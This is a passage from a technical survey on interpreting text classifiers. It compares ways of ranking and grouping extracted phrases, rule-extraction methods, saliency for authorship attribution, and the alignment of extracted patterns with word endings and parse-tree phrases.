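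Normalising means treating variants as one phrase, for example by ignoring capital letters or replacing every number with a placeholder. "Lasted 3 days" and "lasted 900 days" then count as the same phrase. But the network has a separate embedding for each number in its vocabulary, and it may score the first phrase much higher than the second. Merging them would hide that difference.

Grouping phrases carries a similar risk. One can group them by shared words, similar embeddings or, as Jacovi and colleagues did, similar slot scores. Since word2vec places "bad" close to "good", grouping by its embeddings could put "good battery" and "bad battery" into one pattern. Checking that all phrases in a group push the logit in the same direction would catch this mistake.

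### Ranking by total, mean or maximum

The table gives invented figures for five 2-grams in a set of product reviews. Each contribution is the amount the phrase adds to the "negative" logit in a review where max pooling selects it.

| Phrase | Reviews | Total | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of the | 400 | 80.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| not worth | 40 | 60.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| stopped working | 25 | 45.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
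| total waste | 10 | 28.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| utter landfill | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The top two phrases are "of the" and "not worth" by total contribution, "utter landfill" and "total waste" by mean, and "stopped working" and "total waste" by maximum. All three rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The total shows which phrases supplied most of the evidence in this set of reviews, the mean shows which had the largest effect when max pooling selected them, and the maximum shows the most a phrase can add.

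Ranking phrases by their total score favours common ones. Dos Santos and colleagues ranked by total, which may be why "of the e2" appeared in their lists for three different relations. If "of the" adds as much to "positive" as to "negative", ranking by the difference between the two logits removes it. Ranking by the mean favours rare phrases such as "utter landfill", which a minimum count of five reviews would remove. A maximum depends on a single review, so adding more texts can change it a great deal.

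Grouping also affects the ranking. If "quit working" has a total of 20, grouping it with "stopped working" gives a total of 65, which moves the group above "not worth". A class with many ways of saying the same thing can therefore seem to have no important patterns until someone groups the phrases.

### Using the list as a classifier

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, took a ranked list of phrases and measured how well it classified texts by itself. Their network was not convolutional. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory vector after each word. Murdoch and Szlam gave word j a factor for class i:

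β_ij = exp(W_i · (o_T ⊙ (tanh c_j − tanh c_{j−1})))

Here c_j is the memory after word j, and W_i holds the output weights for class i. The vector o_T, calculated at the last word, scales each entry of the memory, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The changes from word to word add up to the final value of tanh c, so the product of all the factors is the exponential of the class's logit. A factor above 1 raises the logit. Murdoch and Szlam call this version "cell difference". Another version, cell decomposition, also accounts for how much of each word's contribution the network discards before the end of the text.

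To find candidate phrases, they searched for strings of neighbouring words that each had a factor above 1.1 for some class. They then multiplied the factors within each phrase and averaged the products over every occurrence of the phrase:

S_1(phrase) = mean(∏ β_1) / mean(∏ β_2)

The score for the other class is 1/S_1, and the larger of the two scores determines the phrase's class and rank. Suppose a phrase occurs twice, with products of 4 and 2 for "negative" and 0.5 and 0.7 for "positive". The means are 3 and 0.6, so the phrase's score for "negative" is 3/0.6 = 5. The score doesn't depend on frequency, so a phrase that occurs once can outrank one that occurs a thousand times.

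The classifier goes down the ranked list until it finds a phrase that occurs in the text, returns that phrase's class and ignores the rest. Murdoch and Szlam tested it on Yelp reviews, which averaged 160 words, on single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and on WikiMovies, a set of questions about films with answers in Wikipedia articles. For WikiMovies, the patterns contained a placeholder for the answer, as in "written by" followed by any name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

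| Classifier | Yelp | Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Phrases from cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Phrases from cell difference | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The test shows clear differences between the attribution methods that might not have been apparent from reading the phrases. However, the gradient scores were norms, so their poor result is weak evidence about gradient × input.

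These figures measure agreement with the correct answers rather than with the LSTM. On Yelp, which has two classes, the accuracies imply that the best list agreed with the LSTM on between 81.8% and 91.2% of the reviews. On the Sentiment Treebank, where the best list came from cell difference, the range is 64.7% to 90.1%, which is too wide to tell how well the list describes the network. Comparing the two sets of predictions directly would have given the exact agreement, which researchers in rule extraction call fidelity. Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness, because a list and a network can reach the same answer for different reasons.

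The phrases look sensible, such as "worst customer service ever" for negative Yelp reviews and "well worth your time" for positive film reviews. In the errors that Murdoch and Szlam print, the classifier found phrases such as "gets the job done" and "witty dialogue" in negative reviews. One of the full sentences says that an actor or director treats the witty dialogue with "a baffling casual approach". The LSTM classified these sentences correctly, so it had used information that was missing from the list.

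A list that stops at the first matching phrase would suit a text convolutional network poorly, because the network's logits are sums. If "total waste" adds 2.8 to "negative" and three other phrases add 1.5 each to "positive", the positive total is larger, at 4.5, but a list with "total waste" at the top returns "negative". Adding up the scores of all the listed phrases that appear in the text would test the list more fairly.

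### Rewriting a convolutional network as word rules

Libovický (2019), in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, counted the matches for each class instead of stopping at the first match. The network classified IMDB film reviews with 500 filters of each width. Libovický found the highest-scoring words for each slot of each filter and turned them into a rule that checks whether a review contains them. A rule for a wide filter required a high-scoring word in every slot. Each review received the class with the most matching rules.

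| Filter widths | Network | Word rules | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 87.2% | 81.8% | 86.0% |
| 1 to 5 | 87.8% | 82.0% | 85.9% |

With single-word filters, the rules were almost as accurate as the network. Wider filters improved the network but not the rules, so the rules missed what the network gained from longer n-grams. Treating each slot as a separate single-word rule gave nearly the same accuracy, 81.6% for widths 1 to 5. Libovický concluded that neither interpretation of the wide filters was fully correct. This is probably because a filter adds up its slot scores, so one very strong word can make up for two weak ones. A rule that requires all the words, or any one of them, can't express that.

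The last column comes from a linear classifier that Libovický trained on the rules' yes-or-no outputs. Its accuracy shows that the extracted words are useful for recognising sentiment, though the classifier may weight them quite differently from the network. Libovický took this accuracy as evidence that the rules fully recover the network's performance, but a faithful copy of the single-word network would not be 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the original.

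### Rules over filter scores

*A Rule Extraction Study Based on a Convolutional Neural Network* (Bologna, 2018) kept the filters and turned only the last layer into rules. The data were 10,662 short film reviews, half of them positive. The method replaces the output layer with a small network called a Discretized Interpretable Multi Layer Perceptron (DIMLP), which has the same output weights but first rounds each pooled score down to the nearest step on a fixed scale. With 200 steps between 0 and 1, a score of 0.287 becomes 0.285. The output can change only when a score moves to a different step, so an algorithm can describe the decisions as combinations of conditions on the pooled scores.

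In a network with 50 single-word filters and 50 filters of width 2, the rule that covered the most training reviews had six conditions:

f_51 < 0.285, f_65 < 0.09, f_70 < 0.275, f_74 ≥ 0.185, f_87 < 0.305, f_99 < 0.06 → positive

The rule applied to 765 training reviews and 76 test reviews, with accuracies of 93.9% and 88.1%. To turn a condition into words, Bologna listed every n-gram in the data that satisfies it. To meet the condition f_74 ≥ 0.185, a review must contain at least one of 1,218 2-grams. The other five conditions together rule out 12,730 2-grams. The rule therefore depends largely on the absence of negative wording, which a list of high-scoring phrases can't show.

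On the test set, the rules agreed with the network on more than 90% of the reviews. In a later version of the experiment, with cross-validation and filters of widths 1 to 3, the rules' average fidelity to the network was 95.3% to 95.8%. Their accuracy was about 73.7%, compared with 74.1% for the network. This version also compared the rules with decision trees trained to imitate the network's predictions. The largest trees matched the network on every training review but on only 61% of the test reviews, so a list needs to be tested on texts that weren't used to make it.

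This high fidelity requires many rules. The later experiment produced between 566 and 652 rules on average, with about 5,000 conditions in total, and a single condition can stand for more than a thousand n-grams. Bologna's rules are useful for looking up why the network classified a particular review as it did. One rule, for example, wrongly labels a film "positive" because it matches "very compelling" and doesn't account for the "not" before it. But the whole set is too long to read as a description of the network.

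Newer work tries to make the rules shorter. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, choose a layer, keep the units that best separate one class from the others, and use a decision tree to combine them into rules. They choose each unit's threshold t with a measure that they also call purity:

purity(t) = share of the class's texts at or above t + share of other texts below t

The purity measure of Jacovi and colleagues depends on how common each class is. Here each share is a fraction of its own group, so an unrelated unit scores about 1 whatever the class sizes, and a perfect one scores 2. On MAGIC, one of four small benchmarks, the rules matched the network's predictions 90.8% of the time with six clauses of 3.6 conditions on average. ECLAIRE, an earlier method, used 392 clauses and matched them 87.4% of the time.

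Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a transformer that sorts Twitter posts by emotion. To connect a unit with words, they mask a keyword and check whether the unit falls below its threshold, which directly tests whether the unit depends on that keyword in that text. But someone has to list the keywords and word patterns beforehand, so the test can't reveal phrases that aren't on the list.

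### Asking people which filters to keep

A list can also help people repair a network. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) showed people a word cloud for each filter. The cloud contained the n-grams that max-pooling had selected in the training texts, with larger type for higher filter scores. Relevance propagation from the filter's pooled score to the words gives the same n-grams. Each network had only 30 filters, ten each of widths 2, 3 and 4, so people could look at all of them.

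In the first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained the networks on only 500 Yelp reviews so that some filters would be poor. Ten crowd workers judged whether each filter's word cloud conveyed positive or negative sentiment. Each answer added up to 2 points to the filter's score if it matched the class that the output weights favoured, and subtracted up to 2 if it matched the other class. The researchers sorted the filters by average score into ranks A, B and C, with ten filters in each, and switched off one or two ranks at a time.

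Switching off the rank A filters reduced the F1 score more than switching off rank B, and switching off rank C raised it slightly. Every rank had ten filters, so the number removed can't explain the difference. The workers' judgements therefore reflected how useful the filters were. On a task with four product categories, even removing rank C lowered the score a little, so some filters whose clouds looked irrelevant still helped the network.

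In the later experiments, the workers chose a class for each cloud or answered that it could be either. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues switched off a filter if the majority disagreed with its output weights, then retrained the remaining output weights. One network classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. Many of the prominent words for atheism were names of people in the training data, such as "Keith" and "Schneider". Removing these names from the clouds as noise would have hidden the network's reliance on them. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off an average of 14.33 of the 30 filters. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages on the same subjects.

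The clouds were less reliable for reducing gender bias. A network that learned to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies made more mistakes about female surgeons and male nurses. Switching off the filters that the workers rejected reduced two measures of this imbalance, from 0.250 to 0.163 and from 0.338 to 0.149. For abusive language, the same procedure increased the bias. Many filters responded to n-grams that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them because the abuse was relevant. One annotator then removed every filter whose prominent n-grams mentioned gender. This reduced the bias on three of the four measures and left the fourth about the same. It also lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on the other.

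Human judgement is appropriate here because the workers were deciding what the network *should* use. The clouds already show what it does use, since they contain the n-grams that won. One cloud in rank C seemed positive to some workers, although the network used its filter as evidence for "negative". A list meant to explain the network would need to keep that filter.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that switching off whole filters is crude when a filter detects several kinds of phrase, some useful and some harmful. The number of judgements needed also grows with the size of the model. The basic version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so collecting ten judgements per feature would require 7,680 in total.

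### Building phrases into the classifier

A prototype network makes phrases part of the prediction, so they don't have to be extracted afterwards. It learns a set of reference examples, called prototypes, and classifies a new text by its similarity to them. Early versions for text often compared whole documents, which made the explanations long. A convolutional version from 2021 instead uses phrases from the training texts as prototypes. For example, it might classify a review as negative because the phrase "waste of time" is similar to the prototype "waste of money".

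This design removes most of the choices about how to collect and rank phrases. Training selects the phrases, and the similarities that produced the prediction are also its explanation. In sentiment experiments, the 2021 network classified about as well as ordinary convolutional networks, and adjusting the number of prototypes during training worked better than fixing it in advance.

The method requires training a new network, so it can't explain a classifier that is already in use. It also compares phrases by their learned vectors. Two phrases can have similar vectors without looking alike to a reader, and the prototype alone doesn't show which other phrases would match it. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about models that seem interpretable by design also applies here.

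### Concepts instead of phrases

Sparse autoencoders can be used to study larger language models that are already trained. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called ClassifSAE, which rebuilds the model's vector for the whole sentence from a small number of features. At the same time, a simple classifier learns to reproduce the model's predictions from a subset of these features, which encourages the subset to hold the information that matters for the task. A penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of the sentences. The features in the subset are called "concepts". For a news classifier, they included one for technology companies and one for cybersecurity and spam.

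Le Bail and colleagues extracted 20 concepts from each of seven models on four classification tasks. The table compares ClassifSAE with HI-Concept, a method that trains its concepts to have a large effect on the prediction:

| Model and method | Predictions kept | Labels changed | Similarity | Sentences per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39.2% |
| BERT, ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.5% |
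| Llama 3.1 8B, HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10.1% |

"Predictions kept" is the share of sentences that keep their label when the concepts replace the model's own vector. "Labels changed" is, of the sentences where a concept is active, the share that change label when it is removed. "Similarity" is how alike the sentences that activate a concept are, compared with the average pair of sentences in the dataset, measured with a separate language model. The last column is the share of sentences that activate a concept.

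HI-Concept's concepts affected the predictions more on six of the seven models, but on all seven, ClassifSAE's concepts were each active in sentences that were more alike. Le Bail and colleagues see this as a trade-off between causal influence and interpretability. ClassifSAE also trained much faster. On the news task with Llama, it took 14 minutes, while HI-Concept took 84.

The high share of predictions kept is weaker evidence than it looks, because the vectors come from near the end of the model, where the decision may be almost complete. For a task with two classes, a single number could preserve every prediction without showing how the model reached it. A concept for "not" would also probably score poorly on the similarity measure, even if it were precise, because sentences that share only a negation may be about anything, while sentences about cybersecurity resemble each other.

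A set of 20 concepts can summarize a whole model more briefly than a phrase list and can include ideas that people express in many different words. But concepts lack the phrase list's direct link to the text. A winning n-gram has an exact position and contribution, whereas a concept applies to a whole sentence, and someone has to work out its meaning from the sentences that activate it. Le Bail and colleagues note that few methods yet connect such concepts to both the input sentence and the model's output.

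## How extracted patterns compare with linguistic units

A text convolutional network receives only word vectors, without part-of-speech labels, but the phrases extracted from it can still suggest grammatical patterns. For example, "was super intriguing" and "is surprisingly good" may lead a reader to conclude that the network detects an adverb followed by an adjective. Researchers have compared what networks respond to with word frequencies in large collections of texts, with word endings that linguists marked by hand, and with parse trees, which divide a sentence into nested grammatical phrases.

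### Word frequencies and text deconvolution saliency

Textual data analysis is the statistical study of collections of texts. The z-score, one of its basic tools, measures how far an author's use of a word departs from the use expected if all authors used it equally often. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of a large corpus, and one author's part has 100,000 words. The expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the author used the word 150 times, its z-score is 5. Linguists usually call a word specific to an author when its z-score is above 2, and strongly specific when it is above 5.

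The same idea works for pairs of words. Longrée and Vanni (2026), in *Hyperbase Web*, describe how a program for this kind of analysis works out how often two words should occur near each other by chance. In a corpus of T words, a word that occurs f times appears in a given stretch of t words with probability

q = 1 − (T − f)! (T − t)! / (T! (T − f − t)!)

Multiplying the probabilities for the two words by the number of stretches, T/t, gives the expected number of stretches that contain both. In a corpus of a million words divided into stretches of ten, a word with 1,000 occurrences and one with 500 should both appear in about 5 of the 100,000 stretches. If they both appear in 20, the author probably tends to use them together.

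Z-scores can also classify a passage. For each author, one adds up the z-scores of all the words in the passage, and the author with the highest total wins. Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues (2018), in *Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)*, compared this classifier with a convolutional network that had 512 filters of width 3 and a hidden layer of 100 units, and read passages of 50 words:

| Corpus | Task | Z-scores | Network |
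|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Latin, 2 million words | 22 authors | 84% | 93% |
| French presidents' speeches, 2.5 million words | Which president | 89% | 91% |
| IMDB film reviews | Positive or negative | 90% | 97% |

The network must have used information that the sum of z-scores leaves out, but that information need not be grammatical. The network's weights are trained together to separate the classes, whereas each word's z-score is calculated independently of the other words. A linear classifier trained on word counts would have been a stricter comparison. The 97% is also surprisingly high, since the convolutional networks of Hechtlinger and Libovický stayed below 90% on IMDB reviews.

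To find out what the network had used, Vanni and colleagues adapted DeconvNet, the method for images that sends a layer's values back through its filters. Text deconvolution saliency starts from the scores that every filter gives every 3-gram, before max-pooling. It multiplies each score by the filter's weights for each of the three slots, and adds the results at the positions of the three words. Each word then has a vector as long as its embedding, and the sum of that vector's entries is the word's saliency:

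x_t = Σ_j Σ_k a_j(t − k + 1) f_j(k)

TDS_t = Σ_d x_td

Here a_j(i) is filter j's score, after the ReLU, for the 3-gram starting at position i, and f_j(k) is the filter's weight vector for slot k. The last sum runs over the entries of the vector x_t.

These scores do not measure how much each word contributes to a prediction. In the earlier review, filter A gave "very" and "well" slot scores of 1.0 and 2.5, so its score for "very well" was 3.5. Suppose its weights add up to 0.2 for the first slot and −0.4 for the second. Deconvolution then gives "very" 0.70 and "well" −1.40 through this 2-gram, although "well" supplied most of the filter's score. The method also counts 3-grams that max-pooling discarded. Because its formula leaves out the output weights, a word gets the same saliency whichever class is being explained.

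In a passage by the Roman historian Livy, the correlation between the network's scores and z-scores was 0.38, which Vanni and colleagues describe as no linear correlation and as one of the highest values in their data. They conclude that the network learned more than z-scores. But 0.38 is still a weak correlation, and a low value is expected when one score is specific to Livy and the other is not specific to any author.

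### A passage from a speech by Macron

The French example comes from Emmanuel Macron's speech of 31 December 2017, which was not in the training data. The sum of z-scores attributed the passage to Charles de Gaulle, partly because it contains many definite articles, which de Gaulle used heavily, and two instances of "et" ("and"), which has a z-score of 28 for him. The network correctly attributed it to Macron. Saliency was highest in "transformations profondes" ("deep transformations"), followed by the verbs "advienne" ("may come about") and "poursuivront" ("will continue").

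"Transformations" has a z-score of 1.9 for Macron, and "profondes" has a z-score of 2.9. The exact phrase never occurs in his training speeches, but the two words occur near each other often enough for the pair to score 4.81. Vanni and colleagues conclude that the combination, rather than either word alone, is typical of Macron. They add that when Macron uses "transformation" with a subjunctive verb, such as "advienne", a future-tense verb, such as "poursuivront", usually appears as well.

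The first conclusion may be true, but it does not necessarily follow. A filter adds its slot scores, so it could give "transformations profondes" a high score because each word is mildly typical of Macron. The pair's z-score describes the corpus and does not show that the network treated the words as a pair. One could test whether it did by replacing "profondes" with a neutral adjective and checking whether "transformations" still influences the prediction.

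The claim about verbs is weaker. "Advienne" and "poursuivront" are more than 30 words apart, too far for a filter of width 3 to cover both. Each word's saliency depends only on the 3-grams that contain it, so the two high scores arose independently. Only the hidden layer could have combined the verbs, and text deconvolution saliency does not include that layer.

The saliency does not show that the network responded to the subjunctive or the future tense. The network received word forms without grammatical labels, and the pattern of tenses comes from a separate search of the corpus. The network could still have learned something about tense, since word2vec often gives verbs in the same form similar vectors. If it responded to the subjunctive itself, other subjunctive verbs should score about as high in the same place, and the indicative "advient" should score lower. The paper reports no such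 test, which would need many verbs, matched for how often Macron uses them, because a single verb could differ for other reasons.

The English and Latin examples raise similar doubts. In a negative film review, z-scores favoured "positive", mainly because of "and" (12.23) and "film" (5.38), while the network's saliency highlighted passages such as "fell asleep". These two words are adjacent, so one filter can score them together, and the combination is much more typical of negative reviews than "asleep" alone, which has a z-score of 1.13. However, this is a lexical pattern that can be explained without grammar.

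For the Livy passage, Vanni and colleagues suggest that the network may have detected "tum" ("then") followed by a participle in the ablative absolute, a Latin construction that sets the circumstances of the main clause. This pattern has a z-score of 3.3 for Livy, based on eight occurrences, 1.7 for Caesar and 4.2 for Tacitus. If the network had relied on this pattern alone, it should have assigned the passage to Tacitus. The discussion also mentions "in ipso metu" ("in fear itself"), but the quoted passage reads "in ipso impetu" ("in the very attack"). Any 50-word passage contains many possible patterns, so it is easy to find one that seems to explain the result afterwards. Vanni and colleagues also print only passages where the z-scores fail and the network succeeds, so the examples can't show how often the highlighted words form a grammatical pattern.

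### A weighted score for each class

Saliency scores did not show which class a word supported, a problem that Vanni, Corneli and colleagues (2020) corrected in *From text saliency to linguistic objects*. In their example, a passage from Donald Trump's inaugural address, "poverty" had a high saliency. Trump uses this word less than other presidents, while Lyndon Johnson uses it much more, so it had probably counted against attributing the passage to Trump. LIME gave the same result.

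They placed the deconvolution inside the network, before the hidden layer, so that each word m enters the hidden layer with its own vector x_m. The logits for all classes are then

y = d + C · ReLU(b + Σ_m A_m x_m)

where A_m holds the weights between word m's vector and the hidden units, C holds the output weights, and b and d are constants. The weighted score keeps only one word in the sum:

wTDS_m = d + C · ReLU(b + A_m x_m)

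The result has one number per class and equals the logits the network would produce if the vectors of all the other words were zero, although x_m still reflects the word's neighbours. With this score, "poverty" had a small negative value for Trump.

Scoring each word alone can be misleading when the hidden layer combines words. The hidden unit from earlier outputs 1 when two words each supply 2, but 0 when only one of them does, so neither word gets any credit through this unit. The weighted score therefore misses the kind of distant combination that the Macron example was supposed to reveal. It can also miss words that cancel each other out. If one word supplies 3, another supplies −3 and the constant is zero, the unit outputs 0, but the weighted score gives the first word 3 and the second 0.

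The weighted score captures the influence of nearby words. "Many" has a high z-score for Trump, but its weighted score for him was negative in this passage, where it appears in the phrase "too many". That phrase has a higher z-score for Barack Obama, which is consistent with the negative score, whereas the frequency of "many" alone would not have predicted it.

The 2020 network also provides better evidence about grammar. It processes each text through three channels, each scored separately, for the words as written, their dictionary forms and their parts of speech. A high score in the third channel shows that a grammatical label influenced the network, because that channel contains nothing else. For Macron, this channel highlighted a preposition followed by a contracted article, as in "du" or "au". For Trump, it highlighted the label for the end of a sentence. His sentences average 14.15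 words, against 21.51 for Obama, so a 50-word passage by Trump contains more sentence endings. Some labels still cover very few words, and a label that covers only full stops gives no more information than the full stop itself.

These patterns come from networks trained on altered texts. Earlier networks relied heavily on rare words and on words that only one president used, so Vanni and colleagues replaced proper names, dates and words found in only one president's speeches. This reduced the English vocabulary from 33,279 to 14,758 words and lowered accuracy from 90% to 81% in English and from 91% to 84% in French. The change makes sense for studying style, but the resulting patterns show what a network can use when the easiest clues are missing. A network trained on the original speeches might use them much less.

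### Checking the patterns against the same corpus

Beghini (2024), in *Stylometry and Deep Learning*, applied the method to Milan Kundera's novel *Le Livre du rire et de l'oubli*. The training corpus had about 11.5 million words from 136 texts by 36 authors, including nine texts by Kundera. The network attributed the novel to Kundera with a probability of 72%. Beghini collected the words and patterns with the highest saliency and looked up their specificity scores in a corpus of Kundera's novels and works by the other 35 authors. "Amour" ("love") scored 37.6, and the pattern of a noun, a preposition, an article and "amour", as in "la possibilité de l'amour", scored 13.6. "La nostalgie" was also specific to Kundera.

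The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because the network is trained to find differences between the authors, and the statistics measure differences between the same authors in largely the same texts. A high score shows that Kundera favours the word or pattern, but not that the network relied on it. Different texts by the same authors would provide a better test, at least of whether the pattern is part of Kundera's style in general.

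Large corpora also make it easy to pass the threshold of 2. If an author uses a word 10% more often than expected, the score is 1 when the expected count is 100, and 10 when it is 10,000. Because "amour" alone scores 37.6, almost any common construction that contains it will score highly. To show that the grammar matters, one would have to compare the share of Kundera's uses of "amour" that occur in that construction with the same share for other authors.

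Université Côte d'Azur reports that its researchers use the weighted score in several projects through Hyperbase. The program now uses a newer design, which *Corpus-driven analysis using Convolutional Neural Networks with Multi-Head Attention* (2025) applies to French political debate about immigration. This design keeps the convolution and the three channels but adds an attention layer, which can directly connect distant words such as "advienne" and "poursuivront". Longrée and Vanni recommend checking what the network highlights against the text, and the program links the results to a search engine for this purpose.

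### Word endings in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish

Linguists can often say exactly which letters of a word express a grammatical feature, so word endings are a more precise test than style. In the Spanish adjective "económicas", "a" marks the feminine and "s" the plural. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict such features from a word's spelling, then checked whether the networks relied on the letters linguists identify.

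The method they used, contextual decomposition, was originally for LSTMs. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it to score whole phrases. It splits every value z in the network into a part β, which comes only from the chosen phrase, and a part γ, which involves anything else:

z = β + γ

In the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review, the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The other methods compared, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, rated "favorite" as neutral or negative.

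The first step is easy for a convolutional filter. For a chosen set of characters, β is the sum of their slot scores, γ is the sum of the other slot scores, and the filter's constant b is kept separate. The ReLU is harder because its output depends on the total of all three. Godin and colleagues calculate how much the ReLU's output changes when β is added, averaged over every order in which β, γ and b could be added. The same calculation for γ and b gives three shares that add up to the ReLU's output, and the constant's share is then included in γ.

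The calculation also works for words. Take "very well" again, with slot scores of 1.0 and 2.5, a constant of −0.7 and an output weight of 0.8. If "very" is the chosen set, adding it raises the ReLU's output by 1.0 in five of the six orders. In the order that starts with the constant and then adds "very", the output rises by only 0.3, from 0 to 0.3. The average increase is 0.88, so "very" contributes 0.71 to the logit. "Well" contributes 1.91. These values lie between the ones from gradient × input (0.80 and 2.00) and integrated gradients (0.64 and 1.60).

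At max-pooling, the method passes on β and γ from the position with the highest total score, because taking their maximums separately could combine values from two different n-grams. The output layer then multiplies the pooled β values by its weights, which gives the contribution of the chosen characters to the logit.

A set's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. In the example, "very well" contributes 2.52 as a set, while its two words contribute a total of 2.61 when scored separately. β and γ add up exactly to the total, but the share each receives is an approximation, as Godin and colleagues acknowledge. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) makes the same point about LSTMs, where dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words is a further source of error.

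Godin and colleagues first tested the method by adding an artificial character to the beginning of some Spanish words labelled singular or plural. When every singular word had the character and no plural word did, the network classified all the singular words correctly, and the method always assigned the character the highest contribution. They then made the character less predictive in steps, until it was equally common in both classes. As they did, the method assigned a smaller contribution to the character and a larger one to the letters that normally mark the singular. The results are averages over five training runs, tested on 112 words.

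This shows that the method can find a single reliable character. It doesn't test how well the method divides credit among several letters that matter together, as they do in many endings. The paper also doesn't compare the method with other attribution methods on the same words, so simpler ones might have passed the test too.

The main comparison used words that Silfverberg and Hulden had divided into segments by hand in 2017. It included only features that they could assign to particular letters, which left 278 word-feature pairs in Finnish, 340 in Spanish and 137 in Swedish. Godin and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which had 525 filters between one and six characters wide, with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the word in both directions. Both networks predicted the features correctly in about 89% to 95% of cases, compared with 70% to 82% for always choosing the most common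 answer.

For each pair, Godin and colleagues ranked every sequence in the word that was as long as the marked segment. The correct sequence was among the top two in 76% to 93% of cases, depending on the language and network. When they also included sets of non-adjacent letters, the figure stayed above 67% for Spanish and Swedish and above 50% for Finnish.

Chance would give much lower figures. For a one-letter ending in an eight-letter word, two random guesses would include the right letter 25% of the time. A rule that always chooses the last two sequences in the word would be a more demanding baseline. It would find both "s" and "a" in "económicas", and "or" in the Swedish "kronor" ("crowns"), but it would fail for the Finnish "olivat" ("they were"), where "vat" follows the past-tense marker "i". The paper doesn't report such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the agreement arises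 because these languages usually mark features near the end of a word. The ranking also uses the length of the correct segment, which someone extracting patterns from an unfamiliar language would not know.

### Useful letters that the textbook leaves out

Some patterns that don't match linguistic units are still informative. Swedish forms the plural with "or", "ar", "er", "r" or "n", but both networks also used "na" as evidence for the plural. This ending marks definite nouns and follows a plural ending such as "er", as in "krafterna" ("the forces"). A word ending in "na" is therefore plural, even though a linguist would assign the plural to the letters before it.

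Choosing "na" counts as an error when compared with the annotation, but it is a good clue for prediction, even though some singular words, such as "kvinna" ("woman"), also end in these letters. The convolutional network's most frequent three-letter set for the Swedish plural was "rna", which excludes "kvinna". The network may have learned a longer and more reliable clue than either the textbook ending or "na" alone.

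Spanish raises the opposite problem, because a letter that usually marks a feature can also appear in words that lack that feature. Final "a" was the best clue for the feminine, but many words that end in "a" have no gender, such as the verb form "gusta" ("pleases"). The convolutional network correctly labelled "gusta" as having no gender. Contextual decomposition gave "gust" a strongly negative contribution to the feminine class, which suggests that the stem outweighed the ending.

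Godin and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general on all the test words that end in "a" and aren't feminine. The network wrongly labelled 44 of them feminine and correctly rejected 199. For each word, they recorded the sets of letters with the highest and lowest contributions to the feminine class. The highest contributions did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 1.000), while the difference in the lowest contributions had a p-value of 0.070, which Godin and colleagues call borderline. They conclude that the network's decision depends on finding enough negative evidence to counteract the final "a".

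The result is too weak for that conclusion, because its p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05 and one of the groups is small. The lack of a significant difference in the positive evidence also doesn't prove that it was equal. The test covers only the logit for "feminine", but the prediction also depends on the logits for "masculine" and "no gender". The network could have failed to predict "feminine" for "gusta" because the letters strongly raised the logit for "no gender". Comparing the differences between the logits would have covered both possibilities.

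The results are clearer for the remaining group, the 219 feminine words that the network labelled correctly. Their lowest contributions differed significantly from those of the correctly rejected words (p < 0.001) but not from those of the wrongly labelled ones (p = 0.585). This fits the idea that negative evidence matters. However, their highest contributions differed from those of both other groups (p < 0.001), so feminine words differ in their positive evidence too.

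### Phrases from parse trees

Deeper networks can respond to longer stretches of text, so the patterns they detect can be compared with phrases. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied networks that read text character by character. One had four blocks of convolutional layers and classified news, encyclopedia entries or Yelp reviews. The other had 15 encoder layers and translated between languages. For each unit (the output of one filter in one layer), the researchers looked for the morphemes, words or phrases that activated it most.

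The candidates for each unit came from the ten training sentences with the highest average activation. A parser divided these sentences into grammatical phrases, and a second program divided the words into morphemes. For "John hit the balls", the candidates are the four single words, "the balls", "hit the balls" and the whole sentence from the parser, plus "ball" and "s" from the second program.

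To compare candidates of different lengths, Na and colleagues repeated each one until it was as long as an average training sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball". The unit's average activation on this text is the candidate's degree of alignment. The three candidates with the highest values become the unit's concepts.

They had tried several other measures first. Comparing how often a candidate appears in the top sentences with its frequency in the corpus favoured long phrases, because most long phrases are rare. Deleting each candidate and recording the drop in activation also favoured long phrases, since deleting "hit the ball" also deletes "hit". Giving the network a single copy of each candidate had the same bias, because longer phrases contain more characters that can activate the unit.

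Many units had concepts with related meanings or grammatical roles:

| Network | Concepts of one unit |
|---|---|
| Translation | legal, law, legislative |
| Translation | what, who, where |
| Translation | sure, know, aware |
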